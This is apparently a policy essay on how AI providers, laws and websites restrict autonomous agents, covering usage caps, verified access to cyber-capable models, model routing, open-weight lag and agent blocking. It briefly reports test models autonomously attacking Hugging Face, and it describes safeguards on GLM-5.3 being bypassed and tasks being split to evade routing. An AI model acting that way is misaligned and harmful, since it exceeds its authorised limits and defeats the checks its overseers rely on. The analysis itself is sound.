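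By the end of October, OpenAI and Anthropic were both loosening limits for their highest-paying subscribers. OpenAI doubled the allowances on its Pro and Business Premium plans. A day later, Anthropic renamed its $200 plan Ultra and removed the five-hour limit for verified accounts, according to 智东西's *Claude官宣取消5小时限额！ChatGPT负责人：最好宣布28天重置期* (2026). EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) reports that the weekly allowance stayed the same. Ultra subscribers therefore can't do more work in a week, but they can do it in one uninterrupted run. Anthropic's *Plans & pricing* describes Ultra as "For your longest tasks". Cheaper plans keep the five-hour limit, so customers on those plans have to pay more to remove it.

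Promises to subscribers also restrict how far a company can adjust these limits. In November a US judge dismissed some claims over Anthropic's advertising of "5x or 20x more usage" on its Max plans but allowed key ones to proceed, according to *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic now advertises the former "20x" plan as having ten times the Pro plan's weekly usage.

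### Whether agent use fell or moved

The April rule sharply raised the price of running OpenClaw on Claude for some people. The Next Web reports that users expected to pay 10 to 50 times as much as before, with hobbyists and independent developers the most exposed. An increase that large probably led some people to stop running their agents, since an agent that tidies someone's inbox may be worth $20 a month to them but not $500.

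The accounts of the cut-off give the number of OpenClaw instances before it but not after, so the size of any fall is unknown. Subscribers also had several cheap ways to carry on. They could connect OpenClaw to OpenAI or a Chinese provider, and after the May announcement some people replying to Anthropic said they were moving to Codex. Subscribers could also stay on the flat rate by switching to Claude Code's looping and scheduling features or writing a script around `claude -p`. In those last two cases, the agent runs as autonomously as before on the same model, and Anthropic's records would show only a drop in use of an outside tool.

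Posts from angry customers are poor evidence of how many left. Most of the available substitutes still allowed autonomous use, and if autonomous use fell, it was most likely among people running low-value tasks on small budgets. A token bill of a few hundred dollars would do little to deter a criminal group that expected to steal thousands.

Price can also restrain large customers once someone has to approve the bill. Axios relays a report that ServiceNow and Uber had used up their full-year AI token budgets by May. If a finance department responds with a monthly cap per programmer, the cap will reduce both overnight agent runs and supervised coding sessions, because the invoice doesn't separate the two kinds of use.

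## Access by customer and the withholding of the strongest models

Anthropic and OpenAI now consider who the customer is and what the work involves when granting access to their strongest models, mainly to limit cyberattacks. They can't rely on token prices for this, because a hospital's security team and a criminal group are charged the same price, and the criminals may be more willing to pay it.

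### Structured access

Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) sets out the general approach, in which the developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets people use it without giving them a copy. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

The arrangement needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who can use the model, for what purpose and with which capabilities. A developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose illnesses could remove medical text from the training data, or it could vet customers and turn away those who want diagnoses. Modification and reproduction controls stop customers from getting around these rules by building their own version of the model or altering it, for example by retraining it to restore what the developer left out.

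Publishing only part of a model doesn't work nearly as well. Researchers at Microsoft worried that their chatbot DialoGPT often produced offensive text, so they released it without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users who found replacement code online could use the full model, while the rest couldn't use it at all. Shevlane concludes that no amount of "how to" information lets people pursue only the beneficial uses of a technology.

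A company that runs the model as a service can answer some requests and block others, watch for misuse, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. Shevlane's early examples are OpenAI's GPT-3 API and a Google image service that recognised the faces of a fixed set of celebrities and was open only to customers Google approved.

Providers decide how much access each customer gets in several ways. One is by spending tier, which OpenAI used for its computer-use preview. This requires only billing records, but a customer who has spent a lot isn't necessarily trustworthy. Another is an identity check, which establishes who is responsible for an account and makes it harder for a banned customer to return under another name. It can also directly affect how long a run lasts. Anthropic removed the five-hour limit on its Ultra plan only for verified accounts. In a verification programme,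 the provider also asks what the customer wants the model for.

### Mythos and Fable

Verification programmes are most developed in cybersecurity. Defenders and attackers both look for flaws in software, and a capable agent can search for hours without help. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in a recent test Anthropic's Mythos model took 31 minutes to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for a known vulnerability in the core of Windows.

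When Anthropic first previewed Mythos, it made wider access depend on building good enough safeguards. On 9 June 2026 it released the next version under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public, with classifiers that limit what it will do in sensitive areas. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with some of those safeguards removed. Anthropic gave it to "a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers" through Project Glasswing, which it runs with the US government.

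In June, Anthropic planned to admit more vetted users to Mythos 5 but had no clear timeline. By November, organisations could apply for access. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) directs those doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research to its Cyber and Life Sciences Verification Programs. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 cost the same per token, so customers can't bypass verification by paying more.

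Governments sometimes also decide who can use Anthropic's models. Gangwar (2026) notes in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that government directives had earlier taken Fable and Mythos off the market.

### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, partly because models were doing more work autonomously. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) contrasts older models that completed a few lines of code with newer ones that can work alone for hours or even days. OpenAI tightened the ordinary safeguards for everyone and began a pilot that gave defenders more freedom.

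In April OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive version for vetted users. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), OpenAI was moving from restricting what its models could do to verifying who used the most sensitive capabilities. It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams if they passed its checks. Anthropic invites only organisations to apply for Mythos, so a freelance security researcher may have a better chance of getting access from OpenAI.

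By the middle of the year, OpenAI offered three levels of access with GPT-5.5:

| Access | Who it is for | Examples of intended work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | General users | Reviewing code for flaws, writing patches |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Verified defenders in systems they are authorised to work on | Confirming that a flaw is real, analysing malware |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Specialists who pass stronger verification and accept controls on their accounts | Writing exploits, authorised attacks to test a system |

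When reviewing applications for Daybreak, the current version of its programme, OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. After OpenAI approves an organisation, an administrator has to enable Daybreak for particular users or API projects. The customer then turns on the Daybreak setting in the API request or with a switch in the Codex app. With GPT-6.1 Terra, an approved customer's API request still gets the standard safeguards if it leaves out the setting. A company can therefore give the extra freedom to its security team without giving it to every agent it runs.

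OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-6 Astra. Fortune (2026) reported on 1 September that only a handful of partners would get its most advanced cybersecurity capabilities. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity under its own risk framework. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, two tests of exploit writing. At release, OpenAI allowed defensive tasks such as code review and blocked exploit writing, but planned to allow more later for Daybreak users.

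Fortune links the caution partly to an incident in July, when models that OpenAI was testing planned and carried out a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face on their own. Checks on customers can't prevent an accident like that, because OpenAI was running the models itself. Withholding a model from the public also doesn't limit how much autonomy the provider's own staff give it.

Most people can therefore use the strongest models the two companies sell, but not everything those models can do. These are the latest terms as of December 2026:

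| Model | Who can use it | Limits on cybersecurity work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | All users | Strong safeguards |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Organisations Anthropic has approved | Without Fable's cybersecurity safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra | General customers | Defensive tasks at release, with exploit writing blocked |
| GPT-6 Astra with its most advanced cyber capabilities | A handful of partners at release, with wider Daybreak access planned | Fewer limits, depending on OpenAI's approval |

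OpenAI also sells a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, through its ordinary API.

### Sending a request to a weaker model

A provider can have a less capable model answer a request it considers risky instead of refusing it. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* explains that, when Fable 5 launched, Anthropic automatically routed prompts on some topics to Claude Opus 4.8, while Fable answered the rest.

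For someone with a harmless question, a switch to Opus 4.8 is usually better than a refusal. But Opus 4.8 was a strong model, so an attacker whose request triggers the switch still gets capable help.

Routing a request to a weaker model matters more on long tasks. Suppose the stronger model gets each step right 99% of the time and the weaker one 97%. The difference is hard to notice on a single question. But if a task takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, the stronger model finishes about 37% of the time and the weaker one about 5%. A person who checks each step can correct the mistakes, so routing could hinder an unattended attack more than a supervised one. The effect would be smaller if the agent corrects its own errors, or if the attacker splits the work into pieces that look harmless enough for the stronger model to handle.

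Routing also affects ordinary programmers. Anthropic acknowledged at launch that it had tuned Fable's safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, counting both correct and mistaken triggers. At 5%, a programmer who opened ten sessions a day would trigger them about once every two days.

The average probably understates the problem of false positives for some programmers. Someone repairing a login system has to discuss passwords, permissions and ways to break in. Even if the work is routine, their prompts look much more like an attacker's than those of someone writing a recipe app, who may never mention security. Anthropic said it was trying to reduce these false positives as quickly as possible.

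As with a classifier for autonomous use, mistakes are more likely to interrupt a long session than a short one, even if a person approves every step.

### Trusted customers and sensitive subjects

Worries about autonomous models helped motivate these programmes, but access mostly depends on who the user is and what they are working on. A security tester who approves every command needs the same permission to write an exploit with a model as a company that leaves an agent to write one overnight. Neither needs special permission to have an agent repair a photo-sharing app.

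| Work | A person approves each step | Agent runs unattended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code repair, any customer | Allowed | Allowed |
| Writing exploits, customer without approval | Restricted | Restricted |
| Writing exploits, customer with approval for it | Allowed | Allowed |

OpenAI could consider supervision when it assesses an applicant's risks or intended use, but supervision isn't among its published criteria. Trusted access may even increase an approved customer's autonomous use, because an overnight run is less likely to stop when the model refuses fewer requests.

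If restricted subjects make up a larger share of autonomous use than of human-directed use, the programmes can still reduce autonomous use by a larger percentage. Suppose that exploit writing makes up 2% of autonomous use and 1% of human-directed use, and that verification stops 90% of it. Even if nobody switches to another model, autonomous use falls by only 1.8% and human-directed use by 0.9%. The programmes would then meet the test for a differential lever, but more than 98% of autonomous use would be unaffected.

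Verification is also weaker for large organisations. The provider checks the organisation when it applies, but an employee, a contractor or a thief with a stolen key may later start the agent. The provider can close the account when it notices misuse, which it couldn't do with a downloaded model, but an autonomous attack might be over by then.

A provider could use a verification programme to separate the two kinds of use. OpenAI already asks Daybreak applicants what they plan to do. It could also ask who will supervise their agents, limit unattended exploit work to isolated test systems, and require records that it could inspect later. This seems manageable with a few thousand approved customers, but checking how every API customer supervises its agents would be far more work.

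### Windsurf and Cursor

Application makers pass a provider's model on to users the provider may never have checked. OpenAI typically uses custom contracts with large partners to make sure they follow its terms and build in enough safety measures for a large number of users. Such a contract can also let a provider stop supplying an application maker.

Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude in June 2025, after news emerged that OpenAI planned to buy the company, which makes AI coding software. Windsurf had less than five days' notice, according to Beam AI, a software vendor. OpenAI's purchase later fell through. Two months after the Windsurf decision, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude, citing a violation of its terms.

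OpenAI similarly decided to stop supplying its models to Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI agents. Elon Musk's company SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it intended to end access on 12 November. OpenAI's contract allowed it to cancel within a limited time after Cursor changed hands, and it gave the longest notice the contract provided for. Until then, Cursor could keep the models it already had but would not get new ones such as Astra.

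OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* attributes the decision to distrust of Musk's companies. OpenAI writes that Twitter broke its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk admitted under oath that xAI, his AI company, had violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI are now part of SpaceX. OpenAI also cites a new level of accountability for how customers use Astra.

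According to OpenAI's help page from September, Cursor's users could keep using OpenAI's models in Cursor's local chat and agent features by entering their own OpenAI API key. They could also install OpenAI's Codex extension or connect through a reseller such as Amazon or Microsoft. But Cursor doesn't accept customers' keys for its cloud and background agents, its automations or its command-line program, so those features would lose OpenAI's models.

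This division comes closer to separating autonomous from human-directed use than anything in the cybersecurity programmes, though nobody designed it to do so. Many of the features that lose access can run without the user's computer, while a programmer could still chat in the editor. But the match is far from perfect. Cursor's autocomplete doesn't work with customers' keys either, even though a person accepts each suggestion, and its local agent can still take many steps without approval. Cursor could also run its background agents on another company's model.

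The September page still listed 12 November as a proposed date, with an official date to follow once both companies had confirmed it. Neither company appears to have announced since then that the cut-off took effect.

Even a complete cut-off would probably have hurt Cursor only a little. Beam AI estimates that OpenAI's models handled about 5% of Cursor's traffic, because Cursor also offers models from Anthropic, Google and xAI. Beam AI argues that the same notice could have threatened Cursor's survival if the share had been 60%. A provider therefore has much more power to discipline an application maker that depends on it than one that spreads its traffic among several suppliers.

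### Safety grounds and self-interest

With both Windsurf and Cursor, the provider acted because the application maker had, or was about to have, a new owner, not because its users had started doing anything more dangerous. The new owners also competed with the provider, which is a good reason to ask whether appeals to safety or trust might be hiding a commercial decision.

OpenAI has a plausible answer in Cursor's case. A company that has broken OpenAI's terms before may do so again, and a provider of a model with "critical" cyber abilities needs reliable partners. Letting developers use their own API keys fits this explanation, because each developer then has an account that OpenAI can monitor and suspend.

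The same arrangement is good for OpenAI's business, though. It turns Cursor's customers into direct customers of OpenAI, and the help page offers them Codex, which competes with Cursor. The violation Musk admitted was distillation, which means training a model on the output of another company's model. Distillation can spread dangerous abilities, but it also threatens OpenAI's sales. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) describes the withdrawal as OpenAI using model access against a competitor. The Information's *OpenAI Pulls Its AI Models From SpaceX-Owned Cursor* describes it as part of the long feud between Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

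Self-interest explains the limits on Mythos less well. Anthropic gives up some sales by turning away many customers who would pay for the unrestricted version. The lost revenue may be small, because most of those customers can buy Fable at the same price and use the same underlying model for nearly everything else. Shevlane observed similarly mixed motives at OpenAI, which closed off the GPT-3 API partly for commercial reasons and partly because it feared mass-produced disinformation.

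Verification gives a provider another way to favour its own interests. OpenAI has a lot of discretion in judging whether an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity, and some applicants may sell security products that compete with its own. A refused company can't easily tell whether the provider judged it too risky or just didn't want it as a customer. Shevlane suggests that companies could hand decisions about access to someone else, or that governments could regulate them. An outside reviewer with access to the applications could compare the refused company with the approved ones and check whether the provider's own products follow the rules it sets for others.

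## Rival providers, open-weight models and limits set by others

A customer refused by one provider can look for another, so one provider's restriction delays that customer at most until someone else offers a model good enough for the job. For many jobs there is no delay. For example, an agent that files expense receipts may need only what the best models could do a year ago, and several companies already sell that.

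The first substitute for a restricted feature often comes from a rival provider, as it did with computer use. If every company that keeps its weights private adopted the same restriction, customers could still turn to open-weight models. Together, those companies could therefore delay access only for roughly as long as open-weight models take to catch up.

### How far behind open-weight models are

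*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures in days how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. It counts from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well to the day the open-weight model's weights became public. The scores come from the testing company Artificial Analysis, whose index puts models from different years on one scale.

The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no open-weight model had done better. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

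These figures are retrospective. Claude Fable 5.2 led on 3 December with a score of 368, against 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the method can't predict when an open-weight model will reach 368. Raschka also notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models. A company that withholds a model entirely could therefore gain more time than the public lag suggests.

Other general estimates of the lag are somewhat longer. Epoch AI, a research group, found that it averaged four months between January and May 2026 on the group's own capabilities index. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, even unintentionally, so the private figure may be the better guide to unfamiliar work. Lags of this size aren't new. SemiAnalysis, a research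 firm, found that DeepSeek V3 roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o came out.

Open-weight models are about six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The leading open-weight model in that comparison was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) give its score as 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They advise caution because some scores come from only a few tests.

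Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview scored 165 on the same index. Anthropic's researchers nevertheless treat GLM-5.3 as comparable. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but other evidence also suggests the model is dangerous. In a controlled test described by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, GLM-5.3 worked out attacks on six versions of Firefox from security fixes that hadn't yet reached users. Each attack cost about $1,000.

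Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that progress in open-weight models made it largely pointless to debate one company's restricted model. Uren is right that such restrictions can't provide permanent control, but the argument undervalues a delay that people use to prepare. During the roughly five months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, defenders with access to Mythos found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A five-month delay in releasing a general office agent would help in this way only if someone spent the time preparing for it.

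### The lag on long tasks

Autonomous use depends on a model staying on task over many steps, but general indexes mix short questions with long projects. The best direct comparison comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models on narrow cyber tasks and on simulated networks that they must attack from start to finish.

One of these networks requires a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, got as far in this attack as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models only four months older.

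If open-weight models lag further on long tasks, a restriction shared by all closed providers would delay autonomous use for longer than human-directed use. But AISI treats its long-task result as weaker evidence than its narrow tests, because it has fewer test networks than narrow tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the knowledge to carry out the next step or lost track of the plan.

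Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates a shorter lag of 4.4 months, based on METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. The maximum task length for closed models doubled about every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead lets them complete tasks about 1.7 times as long. If the best closed model has an even chance of completing a 12-hour task, an open-weight model would have an even chance on one of about 7 hours. Restricting the closed model would matter mainly for tasks of about 7 to 12 hours.

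Mozilla promotes open-source software, and little recent data supports its estimate. The update log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* runs to May 2026 but shows no open-weight model added after Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. METR also considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

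| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | General index, Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General index, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Narrow cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
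| Mozilla | Length of mostly software tasks | 4.4 months |

An open-weight model can match a closed model's score without being an adequate substitute for every customer. Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work. The closed models did best on well-defined jobs such as coding, but Mantell and Stewart report that open-weight models struggled even with those. A company that depends on that kind of work might wait longer for an open-weight substitute than any figure in the table.

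### Hardware and the November chip rule

Few people could run the best open-weight models at home. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Kimi. Even at half a byte per parameter, the model takes up 1,400 gigabytes, while a good gaming card has perhaps 24 or 32 gigabytes of memory. Mozilla finds that the best model that fits on a single graphics processor scores 23 points below the overall leader on Artificial Analysis's main index, and the best that fits on one server scores 10 points below. However, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year.

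Most customers can avoid the hardware problem by renting the model from a company that hosts it. A long run in AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level in August, but even at 4.6 times the old cost, the run would cost less than $6.

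A host can monitor its customers and refuse requests, much as a closed provider can. But a customer who dislikes one host's rules can run the same weights on another host or a private server. Hardware cost therefore matters most for people no host would accept, and a well-funded criminal group could probably afford a server.

US policy could slow the release of new weights. Since 19 November 2026, the US has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Chinese labs had been renting access to Nvidia chips abroad. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access entirely.

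The lag grows every day between releases, so a longer gap lets it grow larger even if each new model is as competitive as the last. If Moonshot's models always arrived 64 days behind, the lag just before the next release would reach about eight months with a release every six months, and about 14 months with a release every year. Ergo's lag of under six months suggests that the maximum would be lower in practice, because the rule doesn't stop Amazon from training models in the US. The rule also can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

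### Revenue, rivals and liability

Providers have good commercial reasons not to restrict agents. At Fable 5.2's prices, a question with 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output costs less than 3 cents, while the 100-step run in the earlier pricing example costs about $6, so Anthropic earns as much from that run as from more than 200 such questions. Losing an agent customer is therefore expensive, and rivals know it. OpenAI offered businesses free use of Codex while Anthropic was tightening its subscription terms.

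Providers might restrict agents more if they had to pay for the damage their customers' agents cause. That pressure seems weak for now, because providers' terms make customers responsible for their agents and US courts have barely begun to decide who is liable for what an agent does.

There is little direct evidence that restricted customers switched. The best example is the OpenClaw episode, in which some subscribers announced they were leaving Claude, but nobody counted how many did. Broader figures show that switching is easy for at least some developers. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to models from many companies. Mozilla reports that DeepSeek overtook Google there on 3 August 2026, after Google led for 51 weeks, and that eight of the ten models with the most traffic that month were open-weight.

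Restrictions may not be why those customers left, since DeepSeek was also cheap. OpenRouter's customers also switch more readily than most, because they signed up for a service that makes changing models simple. In Mozilla's survey, half of developers used both open and closed models, but open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. Only 17% complained of poor performance, while 27% named the cost of infrastructure. For many companies, then, the hard part of switching is running the substitute reliably.

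Customers with autonomous workloads may be more likely than others to switch to open models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will gain most in repetitive automation, such as back-office processing. This use is largely autonomous, and a company that runs the same job a million times can justify the work of moving it. If the prediction is right, a closed provider's restriction would lose more of its effect on autonomous use than on human-directed use.

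### Laws and proposals that bind every provider

A law could stop customers from avoiding a restriction by switching to a rival in the same country. The EU and California regulate companies that develop frontier models, but neither limits agent features.

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the model's autonomy and access to tools are also among the criteria. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The Act doesn't limit how long an agent can run or require these developers to keep a human in the loop. The EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice lists limiting API access to vetted users as one way to reduce risk, but lets companies decide whether to do so.

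The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. This duty depends on how the system is used, so an employer can't escape it by changing models.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, if the attack kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes a billion dollars of damage, so lawmakers had autonomous agents in mind. Still, a company can comply by explaining its precautions, and the law does not require it to withhold background execution or computer use.

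Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), calling for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. A lab would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That wait would restrict the autonomous use of models for AI research inside the lab. The proposals don't limit the agents that customers run through an API, although a bad risk assessment might lead a company to hold back a feature.

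The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is much broader. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. The magazine Reason argues in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would cover current systems. If so, it would ban the models that run the agents sold through an API. People who use the same models for conversation would lose them too, so the bill would be a poor way to restrict autonomous use in particular.

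Governments also can't enforce their laws in other countries. They can fine a company that sells a prohibited model, but they can't retrieve copies of the weights from people abroad.

### Why providers can't simply agree

Even without a law, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google might agree to a shared limit, such as ending every unattended run after an hour, so that no customer could get a longer run by switching among the three. But competition law in the US and the EU restricts agreements in which rivals limit what they sell, and good intentions are not a reliable defence.

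A professional society of American engineers barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected this safety argument as a justification for suppressing competition. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. As that case shows, agreements to hold back a technical feature can leave the public worse off, which is why regulators distrust them.

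An agreement between providers to limit agents might survive an antitrust challenge if its safety benefits were clear and it went no further than necessary, but a company's lawyers would be wary of taking that risk. Each provider can safely adopt a limit on its own. American companies can also lobby together for a law, and the courts protect such lobbying even when the law would reduce competition, so asking for legislation, as Amodei does, is legally safer than a private pact. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, according to Axios, while David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". His suspicion is reasonable in principle, since established companies can often afford compliance more easily than new ones.

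### Arguments against building autonomous agents

Some researchers would restrict what developers build in the first place. Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that risks to people grow as users hand over more control. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code without limits set in advance. They accept less autonomous agents, provided that people keep meaningful control.

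In 1980, computers falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People found the mistake by comparing the warning with other evidence. A fully autonomous system might have acted on the warning.

Two good objections to requiring approval for every step are that autonomy is a poor measure of danger, since the two often diverged in Anthropic's study of API traffic, and that people who see many approval requests stop checking them closely. Neither objection answers the missile example, which concerns a rare error with enormous consequences, because an average over ordinary tasks is weak evidence about such errors.

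In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose an alternative to agents, a "Scientist AI" that would try to explain the world without acting in it. One part would produce theories that account for the data, and another would use them to answer questions and estimate the uncertainty of each answer. The system would have no goals of its own. It could help scientists and supervise agents, estimating the chance that each proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance exceeded a threshold.

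A developer could use a tool loop to turn Scientist AI into an agent, by asking it which command was most likely to fix a failing test, running the command and asking again. The company running Scientist AI would therefore still need to control access. Bengio's proposal would instead help with the danger that a model might acquire harmful goals in training and pursue them whatever its user wants.

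Mitchell's rule and Bengio's design also face a commercial objection. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems which choose their own actions will tend to outperform those that only advise, because they can gather information and learn from results. Customers would then prefer the company that sells agents. Neither proposal would last long in a competitive market unless rivals also had to follow it or the safer system worked well enough that customers didn't mind.

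### Websites that refuse agents

Websites can impose limits that users can't avoid by switching models. A bank that blocks agents from its customers' accounts can do so whether the agents run on Claude or on downloaded weights.

Such refusals became common in autumn 2026. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) relays a report from The Verge that Delta was stopping agents from booking tickets, and that JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab were keeping them out of accounts for security reasons. Yelp admits only agents whose makers pay for its data. Amazon blocked Meta's shopping agent, Muse, on 20 September, according to the Taiwanese news report *科技巨頭紛祭API存取限制 AI代理戰爭掀新篇章* (商傳媒, 2026). Users of agents from xAI and OpenAI have reported similar trouble on Amazon.

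Amazon had earlier tried to use anti-hacking law to block a shopping agent. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional agent that can shop for the user. Comet runs on the user's own computer, but the agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the agent out of its shop, and sued in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law. A district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in March 2026.

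On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit overturned it. The federal law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Smith (2026) reasoned that "whoever" means a person or a company, so it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers, using the agent as a tool. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal charges for helping Perplexity.

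Smith stressed that the ruling was narrow. It concerned a preliminary injunction and didn't decide whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, and a company with more control over its agent might get a different result. According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Websites can therefore keep blocking agents, but on facts like these they can't expect to use anti-hacking law against the companies that make them.

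In future cases, a provider may be more responsible for where an agent goes if the provider hosts it. The law firm Cooley warns in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) that agents that don't go through the user's computer carry a greater legal risk. The browser that OpenAI began hosting in September contacts websites from OpenAI's own servers, so it seems to carry more legal risk than Comet.

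A website has to recognise an agent to block it, but an agent that works through the user's own browser can look much like the user. A browser normally identifies itself with a short label, and much of Amazon's dispute with Perplexity was about Perplexity's decision not to label its agent.

If a website can recognise agents, it can block them and still let people use the site by hand. But the block also stops agents whose users watch them and approve each purchase, so it doesn't precisely separate human-directed from autonomous use. Websites also have commercial motives for restricting agents. Amazon sells its own agents, and Yelp's rule brings in licence fees.

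Competition also weakens these blocks, though less evenly than it weakens those set by model providers. After Amazon shut out Muse, Meta made arrangements with Walmart, Best Buy and other retailers, and Shopify opened its network of shops to agents. Someone who wants an agent to buy shoes can therefore shop elsewhere, but moving money out of a JPMorgan account still requires dealing with JPMorgan. Most of these refusals don't affect a coding agent that works on its owner's files.
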